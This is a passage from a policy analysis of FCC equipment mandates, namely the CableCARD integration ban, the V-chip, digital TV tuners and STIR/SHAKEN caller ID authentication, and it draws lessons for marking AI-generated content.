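Test data is the most fragile of the three supports because it depends on who runs the tests and how they combine the results. In 2018, suppliers' results were available, so the FCC could see that CTIA was asking for a looser accuracy standard than the best system had met. In the 2022 round, the results stayed confidential. The 2025 proposal would open test data to APCO, NENA and the association of state 911 administrators, and let them challenge a technology's approval. It would also require a vertical location system to pass separately in each type of area, from dense city to countryside, and bar carriers from averaging results across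 them. APCO asked for much the same rule for horizontal location in 2004.

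## Cable boxes that customers could buy: the CableCARD rule

Cable companies had a direct reason to want the CableCARD rule to fail, because it made them help other firms sell set-top boxes that competed with the ones they rented out. Wireless carriers, by contrast, gained nothing when a dispatcher couldn't find a caller. The cable companies did most of what the FCC ordered, but very few customers bought a box.

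### The lock and the box

Cable companies scramble their channels so that only people who have paid for them can watch. In the 1990s the part that unscrambled them sat inside the same box that changed the channel and displayed the program guide. Only the cable company could supply that part, so subscribers had to get the whole box from it, usually for a monthly fee. Section 629 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 directed the FCC to "assure the commercial availability" of boxes from manufacturers and retailers independent of the cable company. Congress had in mind the market in telephones, which people could buy anywhere and plug into the wall. The section also barred any rule that would endanger the security of the programming, so the FCC couldn't just make cable companies share their unscrambling technology.

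In 1998 the FCC required cable companies to offer the security function of their boxes as a separate part by July 1, 2000. That part became the CableCARD, which is about the size of a credit card and slides into a slot in a box, television or recorder from any maker. The cable company still controls which channels the card unlocks, but other firms can compete to supply the device itself.

The cable companies reported that they had met the July 2000 deadline and published the specifications that manufacturers needed. According to the FCC (2000), they said in the same report that no retailer had ordered a digital box that would accept the new part.

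The FCC also expected trouble with the cards if cable companies supplied them only to people who had chosen a competitor's box. So the 1998 order included a rule, later known as the integration ban, that barred cable companies from putting new boxes with built-in security into service from January 1, 2005. They would have to use the same cards as their rivals, which the FCC's *Second Report and Order* (2005) calls "common reliance". Suppose a company has 1,000 customers with boxes, ten of whom bought their own, and one card in ten is faulty. Without the ban, one customer complains, and the company can offer a rental. With the ban, a hundred complain, because the rented boxes use the cards too.

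Satellite companies were exempt, because their customers could already buy equipment in shops and use it anywhere in the continental United States.

### From 2005 to 2007

In April 2003 the FCC moved the start of the ban to July 1, 2006. Cable and electronics companies had just agreed on a standard for televisions with a card slot, and the FCC thought the market was still at an early stage. In March 2005 it moved the date to July 1, 2007, so that the cable industry could find out whether downloadable software could replace the card. In *Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein* (2005), Adelstein, who voted for this delay with misgivings, called it the third, but the FCC's orders show only two.

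The cable industry wanted the ban eliminated. It estimated that a box with a card would cost $72 to $93 more than an integrated one, or $2 to $3 a month for each television. Electronics makers and Intel put the cost of the card itself at $15 to $19. The FCC accepted that subscribers would pay more at first and expected prices to fall as volumes grew.

TiVo, which made digital video recorders, warned that a postponement would be as bad as a repeal for electronics companies, and that TiVo itself would struggle to justify further investment in products that used the cards. The FCC answered that a short delay would do no harm. According to the FCC's *Third Report and Order and Order on Reconsideration* (2010), 605 models of equipment had been certified or verified for use with the cards by 2010, only 37 of them after the ban took effect. The FCC conceded that many makers had given up before the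 ban could help them much. These makers had prepared for a rule that then changed, which is the position the judges had feared for Ford in 1973.

The cable industry also challenged the ban in court, and lost in 2000, 2006 and 2008. Its best textual argument was that section 629 says the FCC's rules shall not prohibit cable companies from also offering converter boxes. The court replied in 2000 that "converter boxes" must mean the same thing throughout the section. If the term covered integrated boxes, shops would be entitled to sell them too, which would give outsiders the companies' security technology. In *Charter Communications, Inc. and Advance/Newhouse Communications v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit considered the evidence and deferred to the FCC's prediction that no retail market would develop without common reliance. The judges noted that fewer than 3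 percent of the card-ready televisions sold were using a card.

### The same box, refused and approved

In its 2005 order, the FCC said it would consider waivers for cheap boxes with few features, mainly so that people with analog televisions could watch digital channels. It ruled out waivers for boxes with video recording, high definition, internet access, several tuners or "other similar advanced capabilities". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2009) attributes this policy to the FCC under Michael Powell. Kevin Martin had replaced Powell as chairman by the time Comcast asked for a waiver covering its three cheapest models.

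In January 2007, the FCC's Media Bureau refused the waiver. According to the trade newsletter Cablefax, the bureau reasoned that the waiver would have exempted the vast majority of boxes then going into service. The full FCC upheld the refusal that September because it considered program guides and video on demand advanced capabilities. But the bureau had granted waivers to several other companies, some for the same boxes. Cablefax reported that two commissioners, Adelstein and Michael Copps, complained that the bureau had looked at "the operator who requested the waiver, rather than the box".

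The D.C. Circuit's *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008) held that staff decisions do not bind the commissioners if nobody appeals them. The court added that Comcast would have had a plausible argument if the commissioners themselves had granted the earlier waivers. The holding is sound administrative law, but it gave companies little idea which boxes would receive waivers.

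The FCC then gave a blanket waiver to operators that were all-digital or would be by February 17, 2009, according to TV Technology's *FCC Upholds CableCARD for Most Operators; Requests Input on Two-Way Devices*. The FCC's *Evolution Broadband, LLC’s Request for Waiver of Section 76.1204(a)(1)* (2009) granted a three-year waiver for one-way boxes that Evolution planned to sell to cable companies for $45 to $55 each. Electronics makers objected that cable companies would now install large numbers of boxes whose security technology no rival could use. Evolution replied that there was hardly any retail market left to damage. In October 2010 the FCC exempted all one-way boxes without recording. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that AT&T's U-verse television service had not followed the ban either, and that Verizon had followed it only in part.

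These waivers did benefit the public, because cheap boxes helped cable systems drop analog channels and free capacity for high definition and broadband. But they did nothing for customers who wanted to buy a box. A later waiver did more for those customers. In 2013 the FCC let Charter use downloadable security on condition that it kept supporting CableCARDs and made the new system available to retail devices, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Grants Charter Waiver of Set-Top Box Integration Ban for Downloadable Security* (2013).

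### 55 million and 621,400

From 2005, the largest cable companies had to report on their CableCARDs every 90 days. The figures in the table come from industry filings, as reported by the FCC in 2010, TV Technology's *New Set-top Boxes Driving CableCard Growth, Says NTCA*, and Next TV in *CableCard Deployments Eclipse 40 Million Mark* (2013) and again in 2016. The number of companies reporting varied slightly.

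| Date of filing | Cards in leased boxes | Cards in retail devices | Retail share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 650,000 | 278,000 | 30 percent |
| September 2010 | 22.75 million | 531,000 | 2.3 percent |
| Spring 2013 | 40 million | 604,000 | 1.5 percent |
| April 2016 | 55 million | 621,400 | 1.1 percent |

In less than three months, cable companies put more CableCARDs into their own boxes than customers had requested in over three years for devices they bought themselves. The 55 million cards in company boxes would have impressed anyone checking compliance with the ban, but Section 629 was about the devices customers could buy.

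The ban was also expensive. At the industry's estimate of $72 to $93 a box, it cost between $4 billion and $5 billion for 55 million boxes. At $15 a box, the lowest estimate for the card alone, it cost $825 million. The number of cards in retail devices grew by about 343,000 over the same years, so even the low figure is roughly $2,400 for each additional retail card. The actual cost may have been lower because prices probably fell after 2005, or higher because the low figure leaves out the cost of the slot.

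### Repeal, and what survived it

In November 2014 Congress ended the ban through a satellite television bill, which the Senate passed by unanimous consent a day after the House, according to Lightwave's *STELAR! Congress Dumps CableCARD Rule* (2014). The FCC removed the ban from its rules effective December 4, 2015, the date Congress had set. The cable industry's trade association, NCTA (2015), celebrated the end of a mandate that it said had cost billions with "no real consumer benefit". Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal warned that cable companies would no longer have to make their services work with boxes like TiVo's. NCTA replied that the senators had misread the law.

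NCTA was right that the repeal left the duty to offer separate security in place. But the D.C. Circuit had weakened the detailed duties in 2013, when it ruled in *EchoStar* that the FCC had no power to limit the copying restrictions that satellite companies put on programs. Because the FCC had argued that those limits could not be separated from the rest of the two 2003 orders that contained them, the court struck down both orders entirely, including the CableCARD standard. In *Expanding Consumers' Video Navigation Choices* (2020), the FCC concluded that its 2010 rules on supporting the cards no longer applied to anyone, and deleted them along with the 90-day reports. It also dropped a 2016 proposal to make cable and satellite companies supply their program data and video streams to outside device makers, which programmers and the US Copyright Office had opposed.

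### Reluctance, design or streaming

The streaming explanation is the easiest to test because it depends on timing. Cable companies had 59.8 million subscribers at the end of 2010 and 48.6 million at the end of 2019, and by 2020 the nine largest cable and satellite providers had apps that ran on televisions, phones and streaming sticks. The FCC reasonably cites this to explain why demand for retail cards fell. The number of these cards at the four largest companies dropped from 528,000 in early 2017 to 456,000 in early 2020. But the FCC had declared the retail market a failure in October 2010, when only 1 percent of all set-top boxes and similar devices in use had been bought in shops. Streaming further shrank a retail market that had never grown large. It also met part of the law's aim, since an app can replace a rented box, though the cable company still designs the app.

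The design was poor. The 2002 agreement between the two industries covered only one-way devices, which could receive signals but not send requests, so someone who bought a card-ready television couldn't use the cable company's interactive guide or video on demand. The industries were supposed to negotiate a two-way standard next, but by June 2007 the FCC had concluded that the talks were not making progress. The largest cable companies and several makers reached a two-way agreement in 2008, by which time most makers had left.

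One-way devices then lost ordinary channels too, because some cable companies began sending certain channels to a neighborhood only when a box there requested them. This saved capacity, but one-way devices couldn't send requests. The companies offered free adapters, but many customers told the FCC that these were unreliable. In 2009 the FCC found that its rules did not require companies to give one-way retail devices access to such channels.

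Deliberate sabotage is harder to show. The FCC thought the botched card installations might reflect either "indifference or reluctance" or the difficulty of training technicians for a job they rarely did, and it did not choose between these explanations. Some evidence points to reluctance. TiVo complained that some companies listed channels as unavailable on CableCARDs without mentioning the free adapter, and the FCC banned such misleading notices. TiVo and the box maker Arris also said that buyers of retail devices got recycled cards while leased boxes got new ones.

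The cable industry's reluctance and the rule's bad design are compatible explanations. The FCC left the technical details to negotiations with cable companies, which were better off if the product was limited and late. They could get that result without plotting, simply by failing to agree.

### Where common reliance ran out

The ban did work on the part of the system it covered. To record one program while watching another, a device needed either two cards or a newer card that handled several channels at once. The cable industry published a specification for the newer card in 2003. In late 2004, TiVo said it didn't expect to see any until 2006, when the ban was then due to start, because cable companies didn't need them for their own boxes. The industry said it had already placed orders. The newer cards became standard equipment in 2007, the year the ban took effect. That timing supports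 TiVo's account but doesn't prove it.

The rest of what a retail customer needed lay outside the ban.

| What the buyer of a retail box needed | Did the company's own boxes depend on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A working card | Yes, from July 2007 | 55 million in leased boxes by 2016 |
| Someone to install the card at home | No, leased boxes came with the card already in | Repeat visits, and technicians without working cards |
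| Channels sent only on request | No, leased boxes could ask for them | Adapters that often failed |
| Video on demand and the company's guide | No, leased boxes already had them | No industry-wide standard until 2008 |

This suggests a test for any rule that relies on a reluctant intermediary. Regulators would list every step between what the rule requires and the result the public is supposed to get, and ask at each one whether the intermediary's own customers would suffer if that step failed. If they would, the intermediary will largely comply out of self-interest. Otherwise, the rule needs a specific duty for that step and someone outside the company with a reason to check it. Social platforms that receive marked AI images are in a similar position to the cable companies, because their service works just as well without the mark.

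In 2010 the FCC added rules for several of the neglected steps. Technicians had to bring at least as many cards as the customer had requested, the fee for a card had to be the same in a bought box as in a leased one, and buyers of retail devices had to get every regular channel they paid for. Providers also had to let customers install cards themselves if the device's maker supplied instructions. Verizon had opposed this requirement, arguing that nobody was asking for it. By 2020 the four largest cable companies all allowed self-installation, and most customers who needed a card chose it.

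## Television sets: the V-chip and the digital tuner

A CableCARD worked only if the cable company helped in each home, and cable companies did not want to support it. Television makers needed far less help to add the two features the FCC required in their sets. They built both in at the factory, mostly on time. The first was the V-chip, a circuit that lets parents block programs by rating, and few parents ever switched it on. The second was a tuner for digital broadcasts. Most households had cable or satellite and could have managed without it, but the country could not turn off analog television until enough homes could receive digital signals.

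### A rating on the captions' line

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required new sets with screens of 13 inches or more to let viewers "block display of all programs with a common rating". The rating had to travel on line 21 of the analog signal, which never appears on the screen. Broadcasters already sent closed captions on that line and sets already had circuits to read them, so the V-chip only had to pick out a second code and compare it with the parent's choice. If a parent blocks everything from TV-PG up and the station sends TV-14, the picture goes black, the sound cuts out and the captions disappear.

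Congress left the ratings to the television industry. According to *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (Figliola, 2011), a Congressional Research Service report, many in the industry feared losing viewers and advertising because of the chip. Executives agreed to write ratings after meeting President Clinton in February 1996. Their first version, that December, had six categories based on age. Critics, including the national parent-teacher association, objected, and some pointed out that parents can't tell from an age what is wrong with a program. In July 1997 most of the industry agreed to add letters for sex (S), violence (V), language (L) and suggestive dialogue (D).

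The FCC first proposed requiring the V-chip in half of each maker's models by July 1, 1998, and in the rest a year later. Makers called this impossible because a new model took 18 to 24 months to design and the sets for summer 1998 were already in production. The FCC's *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (1998) moved the dates to July 1, 1999 for half of new models and January 1, 2000 for all of them. The FCC admitted that the second date still didn't fit the makers' design cycle. Because it granted this relief before the rule was final, no maker had yet tooled up for the earlier dates and lost out by doing so.

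Makers appear to have met both dates. By November 1999 researchers in Philadelphia were handing out RCA sets with working V-chips. The FCC had dropped a proposal to forbid stations and cable systems from removing the ratings codes, because the industry promised to pass them along. An FCC task force still found in February 2000 that most networks were sending ratings, and that the others planned to or were exempt because they showed news or sports. Low use may have made that promise easier to keep, since the networks lost few viewers to a chip that hardly anyone turned on.

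### Seven parents in a hundred

The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001) is a telephone survey of 800 parents in May and June of that year. About 60 percent of the parents had not bought a new television since the start of 2000. Another 21 percent had bought one but didn't know it had a V-chip, 12 percent knew but had never programmed it, and 7 percent had used it. Kaiser counted every new set as having a chip, so it may have slightly overcounted owners. In Kaiser's 2004 survey, as Figliola reports it, 15 percent of all parents had used the V-chip, or 42 percent of those who knew they had one.

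Kaiser asked the 92 parents who knew about their V-chip but had never programmed it why they hadn't. Half said an adult was usually nearby when the children watched, and a quarter said they trusted their children. Only 7 percent said programming it seemed too time-consuming. These answers suggest that a family can own a V-chip without using it and be no worse off. Parents did care about ratings, since 56 percent of those surveyed had used them to choose programs without the chip's help.

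But people who have never tried a feature are poor judges of how hard it is to use, and a field experiment was less reassuring. Jordan and Woodard (2003), in *Parents’ Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children’s Television Use*, gave V-chip sets to 110 Philadelphia families with children aged 7 to 10 and followed them for a year. They hid the purpose of the study, and only 11 percent of parents guessed it. They randomly chose 58 of the families to get a lesson in programming the chip and in what the ratings meant. The other 52 saw the parental controls menu along with the color settings and the sleep timer.

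After a year, nine of the 110 families had the V-chip switched on. Another 24 had tried it, ten of them without getting it to work, and 77 had never tried. Training helped somewhat, as 36 percent of the 58 trained families tried the chip, compared with 23 percent of the 52 untrained families. But only six of the trained families and three of the untrained ones still had it on at the end.

Manufacturers created some of the obstacles to using the V-chip. A parent had to go through five menus, which disappeared if she took too long, and then lock the settings with a password. Several families missed the last step and never found out that nothing was blocked. A third of the families said their set couldn't block programs, although the researchers had told them it could. The ratings were also unclear, and only five of the 110 parents knew what the "D" label stood for.

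In 1998 the FCC chose not to regulate V-chip menus, reasoning that television makers had "every incentive" to suit their customers. Makers did have an incentive to improve picture quality, which shoppers can compare in a shop. But most buyers didn't know about the V-chip, so it sold few televisions and makers had little reason to improve its menus.

Jordan and Woodard then removed the difficulty of programming the chip. Researchers went to 28 homes, set it as the parents wished, and asked them to leave it on for a month. The median mother rated it 8 out of 10, and 16 said they would very likely keep using it. These families had volunteered, and saying one will keep using something is easier than doing it, so the result doesn't predict how parents across the country would have responded to pre-programmed televisions. It does suggest that the set-up put off parents who would have liked the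 chip once it was working. Even then the chip left gaps, since it didn't block commercials or news and the average family had four televisions.

The mandate put the chip in television sets but did not give parents the "technological tools that allow them easily to block" programs, as Congress had wanted. In April 2007 the FCC said the chip was of limited effectiveness. A visible AI label would also have limited effect if people didn't notice it.

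### The biggest screens first

Digital broadcasting fits more programs into a channel and lets the FCC pack stations closer together, which frees airwaves for other uses. But viewers wouldn't buy digital sets until there was something to watch, and broadcasters wouldn't invest in programs that nobody could receive. In 1997 the FCC expected the market to solve this problem, but in 2001 Americans bought about 200,000 digital tuners, enough for 0.2 percent of the country's 105 million television households.

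In August 2002 the FCC ordered manufacturers to put a digital tuner in every television that could receive broadcasts, starting with the largest sets. This sequence made sense because the Consumer Electronics Association estimated that a tuner would add $200 to the price at first, which is 10 percent of the price of a $2,000 television but would double the price of a $200 one. Buyers of large sets would pay for the early, expensive tuners, and production volume would bring the cost down before the rule reached small sets.

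| Type of set | 2002 order | Schedule after the 2005 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 36 inches and larger | Half by July 1, 2004; all by July 1, 2005 | Unchanged |
| 25 to 35 inches | Half by July 1, 2005; all by July 1, 2006 | Half by July 1, 2005; all by March 1, 2006 |
| 13 to 24 inches, and video recorders | All by July 1, 2007 | All by March 1, 2007 |
| Under 13 inches | Exempt | All by March 1, 2007 |

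The association, which represented the makers, sued. It argued that the FCC had gone beyond a 1962 law that Congress passed to make sets receive UHF channels, and that 85 percent of households already got their television from cable or satellite. If the same share of sets were connected to cable or satellite, and a tuner cost the $50 to $75 that three makers forecast for 2007, the requirement would cost roughly $330 to $500 for every set that needed a tuner.

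The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in October 2003. Judge Roberts (2003), in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, pointed out that the 1962 law covers "all frequencies" assigned to television and contains nothing that limits it to UHF. He accepted that some people would pay for a tuner they didn't want, but noted that Congress had ordered the move to digital and that a customer who objected could buy a monitor, which has no tuner. He called the FCC's treatment of cost "hardly a model of thorough consideration" but upheld it because the association had offered no evidence for its claim that the price would stay at $200.

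The cost-per-useful-tuner figure is fair, but it leaves out the main benefit, which went to whoever would use the freed airwaves. An idle tuner also let a cable subscriber drop cable later without buying anything.

By 2005 the association was asking for an earlier deadline. Together with a retailers' group, it petitioned the FCC to drop the rule that half of mid-size sets have tuners by July 2005, and offered instead to equip all of them by March 1, 2006 (FCC, 2005). Under a 50 percent rule, cheaper sets without tuners compete with more expensive sets that have them, and each maker has to persuade shops to order enough of the more expensive ones. If every set must have a tuner, no rival can undercut a maker by selling sets without one. According to TV Tech's *FCC Speeds Up DTV Tuner Deadline*, the FCC kept the 50 percent rule and also adopted the earlier date.

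Later that year the FCC moved the final deadline up four months, to March 1, 2007, and extended the requirement to the smallest sets, reasoning that people rely on battery-powered portables in emergencies. Manufacturers had opposed a proposed deadline of December 2006, but TWICE, a trade magazine, reported that their association applauded the March date.

### Fines by the set, and a sticker in the shop

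The ban covered making, importing and distributing analog-only equipment. The FCC's *DTV Tuner Enforcement Actions* (2009) lists actions against nine companies over two years, starting on May 30, 2007, three months after the final deadline. The companies include Syntax-Brillian, Hannspree, ViewSonic and Hauppauge, which made tuner boards for personal computers. Sony, Samsung and Panasonic are not on the list. This doesn't prove that every other company complied, but it is consistent with the largest makers taking the rule seriously.

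In one tuner case, the FCC based the fine on the number of sets. RBR's *Nothing funny about FCC Funai fine* gives the scale as $50 each for up to 1,000 sets, rising to $250 each for more than 50,000. A company that imported 60,000 analog sets and saved $50 to $75 on each would save $3 million to $4.5 million, but would risk a $15 million fine if the top rate applied to all of them. Cheating would be profitable only if the company expected to escape the fine at least 70% of the time. With the same savings per set, an importer of 800 sets would save at least as much as it could be fined. The scale therefore put the most pressure on large importers, which handled most of the televisions.

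Shops could keep selling the analog sets they already had. In *Separate Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps*, Copps put analog set sales at nearly 11 million in 2006, expected another 2.5 million in 2007, and called each set a "ticking time bomb". These numbers are the best evidence that the mandate mattered, because makers kept shipping analog sets by the million until the law stopped them, even though digital tuners had been on sale for years.

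From May 25, 2007, stores selling analog-only sets had to post a warning on the screen or right next to it that the set "will require a converter box after February 17, 2009" to receive broadcasts over the air. The FCC imposed this rule because it had decided that sellers would not give the warning voluntarily. Commissioner Copps thought the rule should have come fourteen months earlier, when Congress set the 2009 date. He was surely right, because most of the 11 million people who bought these sets in 2006 had no warning.

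Enforcement was at least prompt. In April 2008 the FCC proposed $3.9 million in fines against retailers, according to TV Tech's *FCC Issues $6 Million in DTV Fines*. Sears and Kmart, which shared an owner, together faced the most at $1,096,000, followed by Wal-Mart at $992,000 and Circuit City at $712,000. The same day, two manufacturers faced $1.6 million in fines over missing tuners. The fines were small for companies of that size, though complying by adding a sticker also cost very little.

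### Turning off the analog signal

Broadcasters had their own deadline, which slipped. In 1997 Congress adopted the FCC's goal of ending analog broadcasts by December 31, 2006, but it told the FCC to grant a station more time for analog broadcasts if 15 percent or more of the television households in its market could not receive digital programs. Stations also had little reason to hurry, since each could use a second channel until the switch was complete.

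If digital sets had kept selling as slowly as they did in 2001, the exception would have let stations continue analog broadcasts past the target date. In early 2006 Congress replaced the target with a fixed date, February 17, 2009, and dropped the 15 percent test. The new date applied only to full-power stations, and many low-power stations kept broadcasting in analog for years.

Auction revenue helped make this date more credible. The law was a budget measure, and Congress was counting on the proceeds from auctioning the returned channels. Wireless companies bid about $19 billion for them in early 2008. After that, a long delay would have meant withholding airwaves from companies, including Verizon and AT&T, that had already paid for them. The 2006 target had no comparable group of buyers waiting for the airwaves.

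Congress spent part of the money on households that the switch would cut off. A household with an old set and an antenna needed a converter box and could apply for up to two $40 coupons toward the purchase. Congress never offered a similar subsidy to help people use the V-chip. The coupon program reached its spending limit in January 2009 and began a waiting list. In February, days before the deadline, Congress moved the switch to June 12, but hundreds of stations still turned off their analog signals that month.

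The June date held, about two and a half years after the original target but only 115 days after the deadline that had no exception.

### Why the dates held

Both mandates relied on known technology. Sets could already read line 21, and 23 television models with digital tuners were on sale in 2002, before the order took effect. The mandates therefore served to spread technology more than to invent it, and they provide little evidence about whether a deadline can produce something that doesn't exist. Tuners were expensive at first, but makers and regulators expected the price to fall with volume, and regulators designed the phase-in around that expectation.

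Control over imports and retail sales probably mattered as much. Every television passes through a port or factory, a warehouse and a store, and anyone can buy one and test it. The law also let the FCC act against one company's shipments without threatening everyone else's, whereas the EPA's sanction in 1973 was too severe to use. California will rely on similar control from 2028, when its AI law begins to cover makers of cameras and phones.

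The industry was also small enough to negotiate through one association, and every maker faced the same date, so complying didn't put a company at a disadvantage. The budget interest explains the switch-off better than it explains the rest, since the V-chip arrived on time without freeing airwaves or raising money.

From March 15, 2006, digital televisions had to block programs by their current ratings and be able to learn a new rating system. Funai, a Japanese maker, told the FCC in 2007 that its sets could do neither, and the FCC proposed a fine of $7,745,687. Funai then explained that it had misunderstood the question about current ratings. Its sets did block programs by those ratings and lacked only the ability to learn new ones. The FCC's *Funai Corporation, Inc* (2008) ended the case with a payment of $335,000, a two-year compliance plan and a promise to upgrade the sets.

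In April 2008 seven manufacturers besides Funai, including LG, Philips, Sanyo, Vizio and Panasonic, paid a total of $3.4 million to settle investigations into the same ability. LG paid half, and protested that the charge concerned a possible future use and that all its sets worked with the existing ratings.

LG had a point about the harm. In 2011 the FCC was still only discussing whether to update the ratings, so no parent had yet missed the ability to add a new rating system. That is probably also why so many makers left it out. A set without a digital tuner would have gone blank in June 2009 and its owner would have complained, but an owner couldn't tell by looking whether a set could accept new ratings.

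## Caller ID authentication against robocalls

Caller ID shows whatever number the caller's equipment sends, and for decades phone companies passed it along without checking. Scammers exploit this by sending a false number (spoofing), so that a call from abroad seems to come from a bank or a local number. Since 2021 the FCC has required carriers to sign calls cryptographically, which lets the receiving carrier see who vouched for the number. This rule is the closest telecom parallel to AI content marking, because the signature, like the metadata on a picture, is lost if any company along the way drops it.

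### What the carrier vouches for

The system's name, STIR/SHAKEN, joins two sets of standards. STIR comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, and defines the signature. SHAKEN comes from ATIS, a phone industry standards body, working with a group called the SIP Forum, and sets out how carriers use the signature. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for tighter rules, describes the path of a typical call:

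1. The originating carrier, which puts the call on the network, decides how much it knows about the caller and picks a level of attestation: A, B or C.
2. It writes a short token containing the calling number, its own name and the level. It signs the token with a private key and puts it in the message that sets up the call, along with the address of the matching public key.
3. The carriers in the middle pass the message on with the token still in it.
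4. The last carrier fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can use the result to help decide whether to connect the call, block it or warn the customer.

A carrier needs a certificate that ties its name to its key. An industry body called the Governance Authority sets the conditions for joining the system, and its administrator gives each approved carrier a credential. The carrier takes the credential to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, so carriers have to keep showing that they still qualify. *Attestation Levels of Stir/Shaken calls*, documentation from the telecom vendor 46 Labs, gives the usual case for each attestation level.

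| Level | The signing carrier vouches that | Usual case |
|---|---|---|
| A (full) | it knows the caller, who has the right to use this number | A subscriber calling from their own line |
| B (partial) | it knows where the call started, but not whether the caller may use the number | An office with its own switchboard |
| C (gateway) | it knows only who handed it the call | A call arriving from abroad |

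No attestation level covers what the caller will say or whether the caller is honest. Even a C attestation helps investigators trace a call, because it records where the call entered the system.

A signature also loses much of its value if it names the wrong company. Carriers may hire someone else to do the signing, but since September 18, 2025 they have had to choose the attestation level themselves and use their own certificate, under rules the FCC (2025) published that August. Otherwise a bad call could carry the name of a contractor that had never dealt with the caller.

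### The deadline and its exits

The industry started building caller ID authentication before it was required to. It set up the Governance Authority in 2018, according to STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), and Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, urged carriers to join. But a carrier that signs its calls mostly protects other carriers' customers, and only if those carriers check the signatures, so each company had a reason to wait for the others.

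Congress ended the voluntary phase in December 2019 with the TRACED Act, which directed the FCC to make carriers adopt STIR/SHAKEN in the internet-based parts of their networks by June 30, 2021. Carriers that had already made substantial progress could qualify for an exemption, and the FCC (2021) listed seven that had qualified by December 2020.

The act also let the FCC delay the duty for carriers that would suffer undue hardship. Any carrier with an extension had to run a program to limit robocalls in the meantime. The FCC had to review each hardship extension every year and explain publicly why it was still necessary. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) sets out who got extensions.

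| Who got more time | Until | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Small carriers, with up to 100,000 lines | June 30, 2023 | In 2021 the FCC moved the date up to June 30, 2022 for those without their own network facilities |
| Services that a carrier had scheduled to shut down | June 30, 2022 | Expired |
| Carriers that cannot get a signing credential | They can get one | Still open in December 2025 |
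| Small carriers originating calls by satellite (added in 2023) | No fixed date | Still open in December 2025 |
| Network equipment that cannot handle internet calls | No fixed date | Still open in December 2025 |

Two companies also petitioned for extensions of their own, and the FCC refused both.

For some small carriers, the FCC took the unusual step of shortening an extension it had already granted. It had found that small carriers without their own facilities, which resell service on other companies' networks, were a likely source of illegal robocalls. The original extension had therefore covered some of the companies whose calls most needed signing. Those that had planned around 2023 lost a year, but this seems fair, since the other small carriers kept the 2023 deadline and the larger ones had been signing since 2021.

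The credential extension has been harder to end. The Governance Authority loosened its entry conditions in May 2021, and in each of the next three annual reviews the FCC's staff concluded that this had solved the main problem but kept the extension in case some carriers still needed it. In 2025 they found that only 105 carriers were claiming it, about 1.1 percent of filings, and that many of these had not fully explained why. No carrier filed comments defending the extension. The staff kept it anyway, because they lack the authority to repeal it and wanted to study the claims further. In May 2026 the commissioners proposed repealing extensions. The annual review kept the extension from being forgotten but put no pressure on the FCC to end it.

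In 2022 the FCC also extended the signing duty to companies that bring foreign calls into the country. In March 2023 it added the first carrier in the middle of the chain, which must sign any call that reaches it unsigned. The FCC (2023) wrote that success depended on broad adoption.

### One old link is enough

The signature travels inside the setup message of an internet call, and older circuit-switched equipment has no place for it. A call between two modern networks therefore permanently loses its signature if it crosses a single old link, and the receiving carrier can't tell whether anyone signed it.

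The losses compound when a call passes through several carriers. If each handoff preserves nine in ten signatures, about 73 percent survive three handoffs. If each preserves eight in ten, only about half do. INCOMPAS and its ally CCA, two trade groups for smaller and competing carriers, told the FCC that missing internet links between carriers were the main thing undermining the system (INCOMPAS, 2025). *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarizes that round of comments and was published by TransNexus, which sells anti-robocall software to carriers. By its count, eight filers blamed old links and five blamed undeserved A-level attestations.

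Congress required the extension for carriers with old equipment, and it lasts until a workable authentication method is available for their networks. The FCC can't end it as it could an ordinary hardship extension, and the extension isn't subject to the yearly review. This probably slowed progress, because those carriers had no reason to help develop such a method.

Caller ID can also be authenticated on older, non-internet phone networks. In one method, the sending carrier routes the call over the old circuit and puts the signed token on an internet server, where the receiving carrier retrieves it. The FCC (2025) proposed caller ID authentication for these networks. Carriers would have two years to move to internet technology or adopt one of the methods for old networks, according to Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, and their open-ended relief from the requirement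 would then end. In December 2025, FCC staff still described the relief as continuing.

In 2026 the FCC took other approaches to the gap in caller ID authentication. TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes an order that makes it easier for carriers to retire services, with applications approved automatically after 31 days. The May proposal would bar carriers from accepting unsigned internet calls and would require intermediate carriers to sign any unsigned call they receive from an old circuit. That signature would add little information about the caller, whom the intermediate carrier doesn't know, but it would keep the call traceable.

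Some companies may not want their calls traced. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some signers were deliberately sending calls over old links "to launder their identity". An old link would serve that purpose well, and the carriers using it could blame the equipment.

### How many calls arrive signed

Nobody measures every call, so the figures come from companies that see part of the traffic. TNS (2024), TNS (2025) and TNS (2026) are yearly reports from a firm that analyzes calls for carriers, and an earlier TNS release gives the 2022 figure. TransNexus publishes monthly figures on the calls its customers receive, and the table uses those in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2025* (2025) and *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The robocall totals are YouMail estimates reported by the FCC (2020), the FCC (2024) and Briefly's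 *Another Monthly Drop in Robocalls* (2025). The complaints are ones that people sent to the FCC.

| Year | Calls signed | Robocalls and complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No mandate yet | 193,000 complaints |
| 2020 | No mandate yet | About 42.0 billion robocalls by November; 157,000 complaints |
| 2021 | Mandate from June 30 | 164,000 complaints |
| 2022 | Under 20 percent of calls from internet phone lines | 119,000 complaints |
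| 2023 | 85 percent between the largest carriers; 17 percent from them to smaller ones | |
| 2024 | 86 percent between the largest carriers | Just over 4.1 billion robocalls in June |
| 2025 | 85 percent between the largest carriers; 17.5 percent between smaller ones; 38.4 percent across TransNexus' sample in August | Just under 3.8 billion robocalls in October |
| 2026 | 54.8 percent across TransNexus' sample in August | |

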